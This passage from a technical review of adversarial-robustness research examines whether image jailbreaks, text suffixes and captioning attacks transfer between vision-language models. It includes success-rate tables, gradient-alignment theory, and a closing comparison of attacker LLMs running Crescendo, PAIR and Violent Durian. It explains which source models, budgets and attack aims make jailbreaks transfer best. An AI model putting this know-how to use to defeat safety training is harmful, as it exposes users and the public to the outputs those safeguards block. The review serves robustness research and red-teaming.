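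| Images | Chameleon-7B with the shortcut | Chameleon-7B as normally run | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | – | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 1-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the rise from 8.8% to 10.0% is one extra request out of 80. Rando and colleagues also made universal images, using 1, 10 or 20 requests for each of the two shortcuts. All six scored 0.0% on Chameleon-30B and 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6. The images didn't reduce refusals either, so a strict definition of "unsafe" doesn't explain the failure. Chameleon-30B refused 98.8% of requests with or without the images, and LLaVA-1.6 refused slightly more often with them.

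The 1-hot images are the fairer test of transfer, and their success rate fell from 47.5% on Chameleon-7B to zero on the larger Chameleon. The most successful universal images fell from 72.5% to zero, but they were made with the embedding shortcut. The table shows that images made with this shortcut for single requests stopped working on Chameleon-7B itself once the model processed them normally. If an image doesn't work on its own source model, its failure on another model is not evidence about transfer.

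Chameleon-30B may also have been a poor choice of target. Rando and colleagues say that Chameleon models are overly cautious and often refuse harmless instructions. They report no white-box attack on the 30B version, so perhaps no image of this kind would have jailbroken it. LLaVA-1.6 was easier to jailbreak, since text attacks crafted on Chameleon-7B raised its attack success rate by up to 32.5 points. The 30-model experiment of Schaeffer and colleagues avoids this problem because every target was also a source and had been jailbroken by an image in a white-box attack.

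### What a failed search can prove

Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out transfer attacks on VLMs. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and they say their findings might have differed significantly if they had optimised the images in another way.

Some images do jailbreak several models. Each ensemble image jailbroke eight VLMs, so for any two models in that ensemble, at least one image works on both. The researchers could find such an image when they had the gradients of both models, but not with the source model's gradients alone, so the failure to transfer came from the search method.

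The formula for attack success rate makes the same point. With the other test conditions fixed, the rate for one attack method $a$ can't exceed the rate for the best possible method:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(S,T,a) \le \max_{a'} \mathrm{ASR}(S,T,a')$$

A successful attack raises the known minimum for the right-hand side, while an unsuccessful one leaves it unchanged. Testing 870 pairs shows that a method fails widely, but it is still a test of one method. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) similarly argued that the true robustness of safety-trained language models would remain an open question until researchers had substantially stronger attacks. It conjectured that better text attacks might succeed where the existing ones had not, and text jailbreaks that transferred even to commercial models appeared the same year.

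Image jailbreaks have since developed similarly. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports strong transfer between models, and *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer to commercial systems.

Claims of successful transfer need as much checking as null results. In 2024, Niu and colleagues reported image jailbreaks that transferred to several open VLMs, including LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest possible reasons why their own results differed, though they say they aren't sure. By their account, Niu and colleagues counted any reply that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count. They also didn't report rates for the models without an attack. Their success rate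 for LLaVA, about 25%, was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues usually saw with no jailbreak. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the published example requests without any image, the reply was almost the same as the one presented as a jailbreak.

The test is also too small to rule out a low success rate. If an image fails on all 80 requests, and the requests are a random sample, its true success rate could still be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level. Even a rate that low may be enough for an attacker who can repeat requests. The results for the 870 pairs aren't independent either, because many of the models share an encoder, a backbone or both.

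#### "Highly similar" has no definition

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that image jailbreaks didn't transfer unless the source was "highly similar" to the target, but they acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". This makes the conclusion hard to test. If transfer is the only evidence of similarity, no result can count against the claim, because one could reply that any two models between which an image transfers must have been highly similar, even if they look unrelated.

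Knowing which components two models share isn't enough to predict whether a jailbreak will transfer between them. The one-stage and two-stage models had the same encoder, backbone and initial projector. Most people would call them highly similar, and the researchers included the two-stage model among their nine similar ones. Yet it was the only target that resisted all eight of the others.

The study offers no way to tell in advance whether two models are similar in the way that matters, so a developer can't use the null result to decide whether a new model is safe from images crafted on an older one. The result is more secure when stated without mentioning similarity: images crafted with this method on any of 30 models from 2024 or earlier did not jailbreak the other 29.

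*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposed an explanation for both null results and later tried to measure similarity directly, using two standard measures to compare the internal representations of language models. Average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for fine-tuned versions of the same model and below 0.05 for independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent models, so some unrelated pairs looked about as similar as fine-tuned versions of the same model. Gupta and colleagues call both measures heuristic and say that neither is proven sufficient to capture whether an attack will transfer.

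## Why does an attack transfer between some models and not others?

An altered image passes through several components before it affects a VLM's answer, and its effect can disappear along the way. Zhang and colleagues therefore split transfer from a source encoder to a complete VLM into two steps. The first, cross-encoder transferability, requires the perturbation to change the features that the target's own encoder computes, even if that encoder has a different patch size or training data. The second, encoder-to-model transferability, requires that change to persist through the target's projector and language backbone and alter the text.

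If the source and target contain exactly the same encoder, the first link holds because both compute the same features from the same image. The second link still depends on the rest of the target. This may partly explain why VT-Attack succeeds far more often on OpenFlamingo than on LLaVA, although both contain the same type of encoder.

### Do models rely on different parts of the image?

Zhang and colleagues think that both links break because different models rely on different regions of an image. To check this, they ranked the patches of each image by importance to each model and compared the models' top 20%. Their overlap score is the number of patches in both selections divided by the number in at least one of them, so identical selections score 1. They also computed the rank correlation over all patches, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

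| Maps compared | Overlap of the top 20% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP-L/14 | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP-B/16 | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-L/14 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-B/16 | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and Grad-ECLIP | 0.223 | 0.325 |

Two random selections of 20% would share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%, which gives an overlap of 0.111. The selections for LLaVA and CLIP-L/14 therefore overlap no more than chance would predict, even though LLaVA uses an encoder of that type. LLaVA's language backbone may use different patches from those the encoder emphasises. But the two maps may also measure different things, since one comes from the encoder alone and the other from LLaVA as it generates text.

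The overlap doesn't explain why some sources work better than others. CLIP-L/14 and CLIP-B/16 have almost the same overlap with LLaVA, yet GDA succeeds much more often when CLIP-L/14 is the source.

The Grad-ECLIP method, in the last row, finds the regions that CLIP associates with a given caption. These regions agree with LLaVA's better than chance. Hiding them removed more of the caption's keywords than hiding the same number of random patches, so they seem to matter for the output.

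Giving caption-related regions more of GDA's budget made the attack more successful on LLaVA and raised its success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 31.2% to 39.0%. This is better evidence than the overlap scores because Zhang and colleagues changed the attack and measured the result. However, they didn't compare GDA with an attack that concentrates the same budget on random regions, so part of the gain may come from allowing some pixels to change more. VT-Attack was also the second most successful method on LLaVA, although its strongest changes had an overlap score of only 0.130 with the caption-related regions, barely above chance.

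Some methods developed for image classifiers offer a clue about the second link. When Zhang and colleagues added three of them, alone or combined, to the attack by Cui and colleagues, its success rate on LLaVA fell from 41.8% to between 17.6% and 35.6%. They say this is likely because the methods mainly alter a summary vector that classifiers use to choose a label, whereas VLMs depend on the features of individual patches. Changing the encoder's output has little effect if the rest of the target doesn't use the part that changed.

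### Gradient alignment and model complexity

An older theory explains transfer by comparing the gradients of the two models. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the loss that an attacker tries to raise. Let $\hat\ell$ be the loss on the source and $\ell$ the loss on the target. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell$, but the attacker doesn't know $\nabla_x\ell$ and has to follow the source's gradient instead. If the budget $\epsilon$ limits the overall length of the perturbation, the best choice on the source is

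$$\hat\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell}{\lVert\nabla_x\hat\ell\rVert_2}$$

and the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta\ell \approx \hat\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell = \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert_2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the angle is zero and the rise is as large as the budget allows. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives transfer. At 0.3, the attack keeps 30% of its effect. At zero it does nothing, and below zero it makes the target's answer slightly better. A limit on each pixel changes the formula a little, but the alignment of the gradients still matters.

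The gradient size $\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert_2$ depends only on the target, and a target with large gradients is easier to attack from any source. The angle depends on both the source and the target. This matches the matrix for ALBEF, TCL and the two CLIPs, where some targets were easier to attack than others, but success also depended on the source they were paired with.

The cosine is the same in both directions, so under this formula a difference between directions can only come from the targets' gradient sizes. For example, attacks from ALBEF to CLIP-CNN succeed more often than attacks from CLIP-CNN to ALBEF, which under the formula would mean that CLIP-CNN has larger gradients. The formula is only a rough guide here, because it predicts the increase in loss from a single step, while these results are success rates for eight-step attacks.

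Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the source's loss. They measure it as the variance of the loss across versions of the source retrained on fresh samples of the same kind of data. If the loss varies a lot, an attack that worked well on the original source may have exploited quirks of that one model. Complex models, which have more capacity to fit their training data, tend to have higher variance and so make worse sources. They also tend to have larger gradients, which makes them easier targets.

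The group tested the theory on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. For the digits, they trained a more complex and a less complex version of several kinds of classifier, using separate sets of 5,900 images for the sources and the targets. Within each kind that they could attack directly, the simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. Attacks transferred better when the source's gradients aligned more closely with the target's, and simpler models were usually better sources. But the neural networks in the digit tests were tiny compared with a VLM, with only two hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

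Later work on classifiers broadly supports the idea that transfer depends on alignment. Gupta and colleagues cite Waseda and colleagues (2022), who link failed transfer to brittle features that differ between models, and Wiedeman and Wang (2023), who link it to low correlation between the networks' features.

For VLMs the evidence is indirect. Attacks from the small DINOv2 encoder affected the large one about three times as much as attacks in the other direction, as the theory predicts if size stands for complexity. Yet CLIP-L/14 is a better source against LLaVA than the smaller CLIP-B/16, presumably because its gradients are closer to those of LLaVA's own encoder. Neither comparison measured complexity or gradients. Demontis and colleagues also warn that gradient size and variability are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so they can't be used to compare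 CLIP with DINOv2. The cosine between gradients doesn't have this restriction and can be computed for open VLMs.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

According to Gupta and colleagues, image jailbreaks fail to transfer because of where the attack takes place. Attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations line up geometrically.

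They show this first for two very simple networks. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers and then computes one output from it:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The vector $w$, called the readout, gives the weight of each number. The second network uses an invertible matrix $Q$ to change the representation, and changes the readout to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w$$

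The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input.

If an attacker alters the input, the second network's output is

$$\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x+\delta) = w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta)$$

which is also the first network's output. The attack transfers exactly, whatever $Q$ is.

If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ directly to the representation, the first network's output rises by $w\cdot\delta$. The second network's output is

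$$\tilde w\cdot(\tilde\phi(x)+\delta) = f(x) + w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

The attack harms both networks equally only if $w\cdot(Q\delta) = w\cdot\delta$. For example, suppose the representation has two numbers, and $w$ and $\delta$ are both $(1,0)$. The attack raises the first network's output by 1. If $Q$ rotates vectors by 90 degrees, $Q\delta$ is $(0,1)$ and the second network's output doesn't change.

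Gupta and colleagues then ask what happens when $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. For a given length, the strongest attack on the first network points in the direction of $w$. The transfer ratio, meaning the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first, is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. The average of $R$ is zero, and half the time the attack pushes the second network's output in the wrong direction. The average size of $R$ is

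$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often use representations with $H = 4096$ numbers. The formula then gives about 0.012, so the attack keeps just over 1% of its effect on average. The chance that it keeps at least 10% is below three in a billion.

This is the older theory applied to the representation instead of the input. The gradient of the output with respect to the representation is $w$ in the first network and $Q^{\top}w$ in the second, and $R$ is the cosine of the angle between them. An input attack transfers perfectly because the two networks have identical input gradients. The two theories therefore agree, and the newer one also explains why representation gradients can be unaligned even when the models behave identically.

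The same calculation may explain why source ensembles fail to produce transferable attacks. Suppose eight networks have readouts at right angles to one another. A single perturbation that pushes equally along all eight directions has $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 35%, of the maximum effect on each. A 4096-dimensional space has ample room for eight such directions, but combining them brings the perturbation no closer to the readout of a ninth, unrelated network. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in image jailbreaks. Jailbreaking eight VLMs together was about as easy as jailbreaking one, but the images had no effect on a ninth. The comparison is loose because those attacks were applied to pixels and, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

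### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same architecture, each trained from a different random start. They optimised universal perturbations to make images of one class look like another. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the source, while perturbations added to an inner layer worked on the source but much less well on the others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations haven't yet diverged much there. Using up to seven source models instead of one made no clear difference.

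For language models, the group attacked the representation with a soft prompt, a series of vectors that go before the user's text and don't have to correspond to words. They optimised 80 such vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then gave the same vectors to other models with the same $H$. Across eight independently developed models, the prompts almost never worked on a model other than the source.

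Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts did transfer between versions of one model. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 models including the original. Many of the soft prompts worked as well on the other versions as on the source. However, the attack was unstable. Its success on the source itself varied greatly with the random starting point, which they list as a limitation.

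The average cosine similarity between representations fits these results. It was close to 1 between the fine-tuned versions and close to 0 between the independent models. But no pairs fell in between, so the test can't show how similar the representations must be for an attack to transfer. The fine-tuned versions also share nearly all their weights, so any measure of how closely related the models are would separate them from the independent models equally well.

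Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gave a less clear result, since some independent pairs scored about as high as the fine-tuned versions. The theory can explain this. CKA compares the relationships between inputs within each model, such as whether two prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. A rotation doesn't change those relationships, so the rotated network in the derivation would have a perfect CKA score of 1 with the original, even though representation attacks between them would almost always fail. A high CKA score is therefore not enough to predict transfer. Cosine similarity does detect the rotation, because it compares the vectors number by number.

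*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that models' internal representations converge as the models grow. Gupta and colleagues suggest that representation attacks might then start to transfer widely. But by their own derivation, this would require the representations to match coordinate by coordinate, so the attacks would still fail if models converged only up to a rotation.

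#### The projector as a suspect

For VLMs, the same group looked for the component where representations stop matching. They passed 100 small photographs through VLMs with the same $H$ and compared the representations after the vision encoder, after the projector, and in the last layer of the language backbone. They reported that no pair of VLMs had similar representations after the projector, although CKA was high for some groups. In the last layer, VLMs with the same language backbone had very similar representations again.

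They then optimised universal noise on an image's features after the projector, using only the language backbone, and this attack transferred to other models. They conclude that image jailbreaks don't transfer because the projectors differ too much, while the language backbones are similar enough for the feature attack to transfer.

Jailbreaks also failed to transfer between the one-stage and two-stage models, which suggests the same explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the projector was the cause because joint training in the two-stage model starts from a projector that has already been trained.

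The evidence that the projector stops attacks from transferring is still incomplete. An attack on the features after the projector bypasses both the encoder and the projector, so its success doesn't show which of the two stops an attack on the image itself. For VLMs with the same encoder, the projector is the more likely cause. The study's abstract also claims that attacks transfer when VLMs' representations are sufficiently aligned after the projector, but the study found no pair of VLMs with similar representations there. The backbones may have been similar because they started from the same language model, as the fine-tuned Llama models did.

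### Are pixels inputs or representations?

Gupta and colleagues explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer by treating them as representation attacks rather than input attacks. They argue that text is the real input for this type of VLM because its backbone began as a language model. An image reaches the backbone only as a set of vectors, much like a soft prompt, and its effect is similar to altering the model's internal activity directly.

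The comparison is reasonable if we consider only the backbone, but the mathematical result doesn't carry over to pixels. In the derivation, the attacker adds the same vector $\delta$ to both representations. When someone sends an image to a second VLM, however, that model's encoder and projector turn the pixels into new vectors, which may suit its own backbone. If the two VLMs computed the same function of their pixels and text, the jailbreak would transfer exactly, however different their representations were. Under the study's definitions, it would be an input attack.

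An image jailbreak that fails to transfer therefore shows that the two VLMs respond differently to that image. Different representations don't necessarily cause this, since $Q$ can change all the vectors without changing any answer. One possible cause is that training makes VLMs agree on ordinary photographs but not on images unlike any they have seen. Gupta and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the features that VLMs extract from images as brittle and model-specific.

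Calling pixels a representation also makes the theory hard to test. Pixel attacks transfer between classifiers, and some transfer between VLMs when the aim is only to make a caption wrong. If pixels count as an input whenever an attack transfers and as a representation whenever it doesn't, the label doesn't explain why attacks transfer. Measuring how closely the source and target VLMs' gradients with respect to the pixels align would avoid having to classify pixels as either.

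One could also test the theory directly on language models by rearranging a model's weights without changing its answers, then checking whether soft prompts stop working on the rearranged copy. Gupta and colleagues mention random permutations of the weights as a possible defence but don't try them.

### Why does a matching encoder help some attacks and not others?

A matching encoder helped the captioning attacks on LLaVA but not the image jailbreaks. The two studies used very different attacks, which may explain the apparent conflict.

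| | Captioning attacks from an encoder | Image jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | change the image's features | make harmful answers more likely |
| What the attack optimises through | the source encoder | the whole source VLM |
| Scope | one perturbation per image | one image for all requests |
| Budget | 8/255 | none |
| Counts as a success if | the caption no longer fits | the target gives a harmful and useful answer |

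#### The aim of the attack

The difference in aim probably matters most. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that an altered image causes in the encoder's features. A captioning attack makes $\Delta h$ large. Its exact direction is less important, because many wrong captions count as a success. A jailbreak has to move the features in a direction that makes particular answers more likely. Call this direction $g_S$ in the source and $g_T$ in the target. The attack makes $g_S\cdot\Delta h$ large, while its effect on the target is about

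$$g_T\cdot\Delta h$$

If the two VLMs have exactly the same encoder, $\Delta h$ is the same in both. But $g_S$ and $g_T$ depend on everything after the encoder, and if they are nearly perpendicular, the jailbreak has almost no effect on the target. A shared encoder guarantees the first of the two links that Zhang and colleagues describe. That link alone is often enough to make a caption wrong, but a jailbreak also needs the second link to preserve one particular effect.

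No study has tested this explanation by changing only the attack's aim. The closest case is Schlarmann and Hein's attack, which optimises through a whole VLM but only tries to make the caption wrong. When crafted on BLIP-2, it succeeded less often on LLaVA than VT-Attack did when crafted on CLIP-L/14. Optimising through the whole model might have weakened transfer, but the mismatch between BLIP-2's encoder and LLaVA's could account for the whole difference, because VT-Attack crafted on SigLIP does no better than Schlarmann and Hein's attack.

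#### One image for all requests

The available evidence doesn't support universality as the main reason jailbreak images fail to transfer, though an image that has to work for every request might depend more on the details of its source model. Rando and colleagues made a separate image for each request, and those images still failed on other models. Universal pixel perturbations did transfer between the classifiers that Gupta and colleagues tested. Neither result is conclusive for LLaVA-type VLMs, because Chameleon, the model family Rando and colleagues studied, has a different design and the classifiers all had the same architecture.

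Gupta and colleagues also compared their approach with earlier studies that reported some transfer of image attacks between VLMs. Some of those attacks changed the image's meaning, some only made the output more toxic in general, and others aimed at a specific output instead of a universal jailbreak. The group says it is still unclear which of these differences is decisive.

#### The budget

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the jailbreak search had too much freedom, since it could change every pixel by any amount. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible versions, compared with about $10^{100}$ for a text attack that chooses 20 tokens. They suggest that with so many options, the search can easily find an image that exploits one model, or eight, without finding a weakness that other models share. Constraining the search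 might therefore improve transfer.

The number of possible images can't fully explain why some attacks fail to transfer. With a budget of 8/255, each colour channel of a pixel can take up to 17 values, so a 512 × 512 image has about $10^{970{,}000}$ possible versions. Captioning attacks search a similarly large space, and they often transfer.

Tests of larger budgets give mixed results. In the classifier experiments of Gupta and colleagues, a larger budget made the attack stronger on the source but didn't improve transfer. Their smallest budget was 0.25, about eight times 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the captioning tests, doubling the budget made GDA more successful on LLaVA. A larger budget may help transfer up to some point and then mostly help the attack exploit the source, but these experiments differ too much to locate that point.

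A controlled test would use two VLMs with the same frozen encoder and give both attacks the same budget, the same number of steps and one image per request. If the caption attack transferred and the jailbreak did not, their different aims would be the likely cause. If neither transferred, the jailbreak's lack of a budget or its universality could not alone explain the difference in transfer.

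## Does it matter whether the image or the text is attacked?

Most research on transfer studies attacks on the image, but a VLM also takes text, and an attacker can change either or both. An attack on the text can keep almost all of its white-box success when transferred between two models, even if an attack on the image barely transfers between them.

### Image, text and joint attacks on matching models

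In 2023, Lu and colleagues compared attacks on the image, the text and both across ALBEF, TCL and the two CLIP models. Their image attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 2/255. Their text attack, BERT-Attack, replaced one word of the caption. Sep-Attack combined the two without coordinating them, while their own set-level guidance attack (SGA) used each input to guide the changes to the other. The table shows the success rates on Flickr30k with ALBEF as the source, for retrieving the right caption for an image (R@1).

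| What the attack changes | ALBEF (white-box) | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (PGD) | 52.5% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| One word only (BERT-Attack) | 11.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Both, separately (Sep-Attack) | 65.7% | 17.6% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Both, coordinated (SGA) | 97.2% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 34.9% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that attacks on both the image and the text transfer best. Even these attacks lost much of their effect when transferred to another model. TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF, but SGA's success rate on TCL was less than half its rate on ALBEF, and Sep-Attack's was about a quarter of its rate on ALBEF.

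SGA does better on TCL partly because it moves the image away from all its captions at once. Each photograph in Flickr30k has five captions, and an attack that moves the image away from one may leave it close to another, so the target model can still match it to a correct caption. Of the images that Sep-Attack used successfully against ALBEF, 42% to 47% failed to fool another model for this reason. SGA reduced that share to between 29% and 39%.

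Attacking both inputs helped in fewer cases than the group's conclusion suggests. The four models form 12 pairs of different source and target models. Sep-Attack beat the one-word attack by more than two points in only two pairs, from ALBEF to TCL and from TCL to ALBEF. In the other ten, adding the image attack made almost no difference, and in three of those it slightly lowered the success rate.

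Newer joint attacks succeed more often than the 2023 rates suggest. *On Success and Simplicity* repeated the comparison in 2026 with the same budgets. From ALBEF to TCL, the older attacks scored about the same as before: 3.7% for the image alone, 12.8% for one word and 45.8% for SGA. The study's own joint attack reached 63.7%. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) also reports a joint attack that beat SGA by 14.75 points on this pair.

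The 2026 attack is slightly weaker than SGA on ALBEF (94.8% against 97.0%), so its better transfer doesn't come from a stronger effect on the source model. It seems to transfer better partly because it does less to ALBEF. SGA rewrites the caption a second time after altering the image. In the study, removing that step raised SGA's success rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT from 32.4% to 35.7%, even though it left the altered image and caption closer together on ALBEF.

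All these rates are for R@1. Under the stricter R@10, the new attack succeeds 31.5% of the time from ALBEF to TCL, while the attacks that change only the image or only one word each succeed less than 1% of the time.

### Which input does the work?

The success rate of a joint attack doesn't show how much each input contributes. In *MAA*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025) therefore ran SGA with and without its text changes, and tested BERT-Attack separately. They crafted all the attacks on CLIP-ViT, with an image budget of 4/255 and a text budget of one word.

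| Target | Image only (SGA) | One word only (BERT-Attack) | Both (SGA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT (white-box) | 98.0% | 28.3% | 99.5% |
| CLIP-CNN | 15.3% | 30.3% | 44.0% |
| A larger CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 15.6% | 24.8% | 32.1% |
| ALBEF | 5.1% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| TCL | 7.1% | 9.6% | 16.3% |

On the source model, altering the image accounts for nearly all of the attack's success, but on every other model, replacing one word has more effect than altering the whole image.

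Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in visual grounding, where a model locates the part of a picture that a phrase describes. A version of ALBEF trained for this task scored 51.2% without an attack. Images altered to fool the retrieval version of ALBEF lowered the score only to 49.9%, although the two versions are closely related. Changing one word lowered it to 46.0%.

The image attacks are weak partly because of the methods they use. The study's own joint attack uses the same text technique as the others but alters the image differently, and it reached a 41.1% success rate on TCL, compared with 16.3% for SGA. Most of that gain must come from the different way of altering the image.

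### Why one changed word transfers so well

The choice of source model hardly matters for one-word attacks, as Yu and colleagues' results also showed. The contrast with image attacks is clearest when the target stays fixed. *On Success and Simplicity* reports these rates with CLIP-ViT as the target.

| Source (target: CLIP-ViT) | Image only (PGD) | One word only (BERT-Attack) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT (white-box) | 69.6% | 28.3% |
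| ALBEF | 8.3% | 29.2% |
| TCL | 7.2% | 29.6% |
| CLIP-CNN | 0.7% | 27.1% |

This text attack works no better against CLIP-ViT when the attacker has CLIP-ViT's own weights than when the attacker has those of ALBEF or TCL. When transferred from CLIP-CNN, the text attack keeps 96% of its white-box success rate, while the image attack keeps 1%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the success of text attacks depends less on the source model because most of these models share a text encoder. That may help explain transfer between ALBEF and TCL, but CLIP has a different text encoder, and text attacks made on ALBEF work just as well on CLIP as those made on CLIP itself.

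Another possible reason is the small number of options. BERT-Attack replaces one word with a candidate suggested by a separate language model, BERT, from a list of ten in Lu and colleagues' tests. If attacks on two source models target the same word, they therefore draw the replacement from the same short list, whereas two image attacks can produce completely different pixel patterns.

A changed word may also change what the caption means. An image perturbation limited to 2/255 leaves a photograph looking the same, but *On Success and Simplicity* notes that earlier studies limited only the number of replaced words, not their meaning. If "dog" becomes "cat" in the caption of a dog photograph, the caption is wrong, and a model that stops matching the two is arguably right. Such a change would count as a successful attack on any good model, whichever source model was used to choose it.

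One of the study's defence tests supports this explanation. The defender knew which word the attack had changed, and either replaced it with a random string or deleted it. SGA's success rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT fell only from 32.4% to 30.3% with one defence and 27.9% with the other. The attack's choice of replacement word therefore did little of the harm. Much of the harm probably came from losing the original word, although SGA's changes to the image remained and also contributed.

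Determining which input is more vulnerable is harder, because changes to pixels and words have no common unit. Raising the image budget from 2/255 to 8/255, with the text budget unchanged, increased SGA's success rate on this pair from 32.4% to 42.9%. A tester can make either input look more vulnerable by giving it a larger budget.

### Text attacks on text-generating models

An attacker can append a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request to make a text-generating VLM comply. Gupta and colleagues tested whether such suffixes transfer between 16 VLMs from the Prismatic suite, without giving the models any images. They optimised each suffix on two VLMs at a time, using 25 harmful requests, then tried it on the other 14 with different requests. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

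Some text suffixes worked as well on new models as on the two source models. A single suffix could have a success rate of 0% on one target and 100% on another, so an average over the 14 targets would be a poor guide to the result on any one of them. By contrast, image jailbreaks crafted on eight VLMs at once, mostly from the same suite, failed on every model outside the ensemble.

Gupta and colleagues found "some indication" that suffixes transfer better to VLMs whose language backbone comes from the same family as the source models' backbones. They based this on scatter plots coloured by family. They saw little or no sign that sharing a vision component made a difference.

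That last result is unsurprising, since a VLM doesn't use its vision encoder or projector when it has no image. Those components could affect the outcome only through changes that training on images made to the backbone. The experiment is therefore close to a test of 16 fine-tuned language models. It doesn't show whether the suffixes would still work if the request included a picture, as requests often do in practice.

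Rando and colleagues' tests on Chameleon allow a more direct comparison because they used the same source and target models for both modalities. Text attacks crafted on Chameleon-7B transferred to LLaVA-1.6, but image attacks did not.

### Two models can be close for text and distant for images

Similarity between two models isn't a single quantity, because a pair can be close for text attacks but not for image attacks. The results for CLIP-CNN and CLIP-ViT, and for Chameleon-7B and LLaVA-1.6, show this.

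The gradient theory of transfer gives a simple reason. Let $\delta_I$ be the change to the image and $\delta_W$ the change to the text, treated as a shift in the vectors that represent the words. The target's loss then rises by about

$$\Delta\ell \approx \delta_I\cdot\nabla_I\ell + \delta_W\cdot\nabla_W\ell$$

where $\nabla_I\ell$ and $\nabla_W\ell$ are the target's gradients with respect to the image and the text. Each term depends on how well the source's gradient for that input aligns with the target's. Nothing makes the two alignments equal, because the image and the text pass through different components before they meet. The formula is rougher for text than for images, since words change in jumps, but the separation into two terms is useful even so.

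In a LLaVA-type VLM, a text suffix goes straight to the language backbone, so text attacks are likely to transfer between VLMs with related backbones. An altered image passes through the encoder and projector first, so two VLMs with the same backbone may process it very differently. A model can also be a good source for image attacks but unusable for text attacks. The best source for captioning attacks on LLaVA was CLIP-L/14, an image encoder that cannot be used to craft a text suffix for LLaVA because it has no language backbone.

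Even when only the image is attacked, the features two models share don't reliably predict how well attacks transfer between them. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports that universal image perturbations made on CLIP-ViT transfer better to CLIP-CNN than to ALBEF or TCL, and attributes this to the similar training objectives of the two CLIP models. Yet adversarial images made with PGD on CLIP-CNN succeed less often on CLIP-ViT (0.7%) than on TCL (3.8%), which was trained with a different objective.

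A tester needs separate source-target matrices for image and text attacks, because the best source model for one may be poor or even unusable for the other.

### When a language model writes the attack

Some tests replace the gradient-based source with a language model that writes prompts meant to get harmful answers from the target. Changing this attacker model can change the measured success rate as much as changing a gradient-based source can.

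*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial and open multimodal models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Gemini. GPT-4o wrote the attack prompts in the main experiments. For a smaller comparison, the researchers replaced it with DeepSeek-V3 but kept the 50 harmful goals, the targets and the three attack strategies the same. The judge, GPT-5.2, counted a run as a success only if the target fully complied.

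| Strategy | Mean success rate, GPT-4o as attacker | Mean success rate, DeepSeek-V3 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 25% | 69% |
| PAIR | 69% | 83% |
| Violent Durian | 25% | 40% |

The swap also changed how the strategies compared. Crescendo and Violent Durian looked equally effective with GPT-4o as the attacker, but were 29 points apart with DeepSeek-V3. A tester who had used only GPT-4o would have underestimated how vulnerable the targets were and how much the two methods differed. Neither attacker refused to write the prompts in any run, so outright refusals don't explain the gap.

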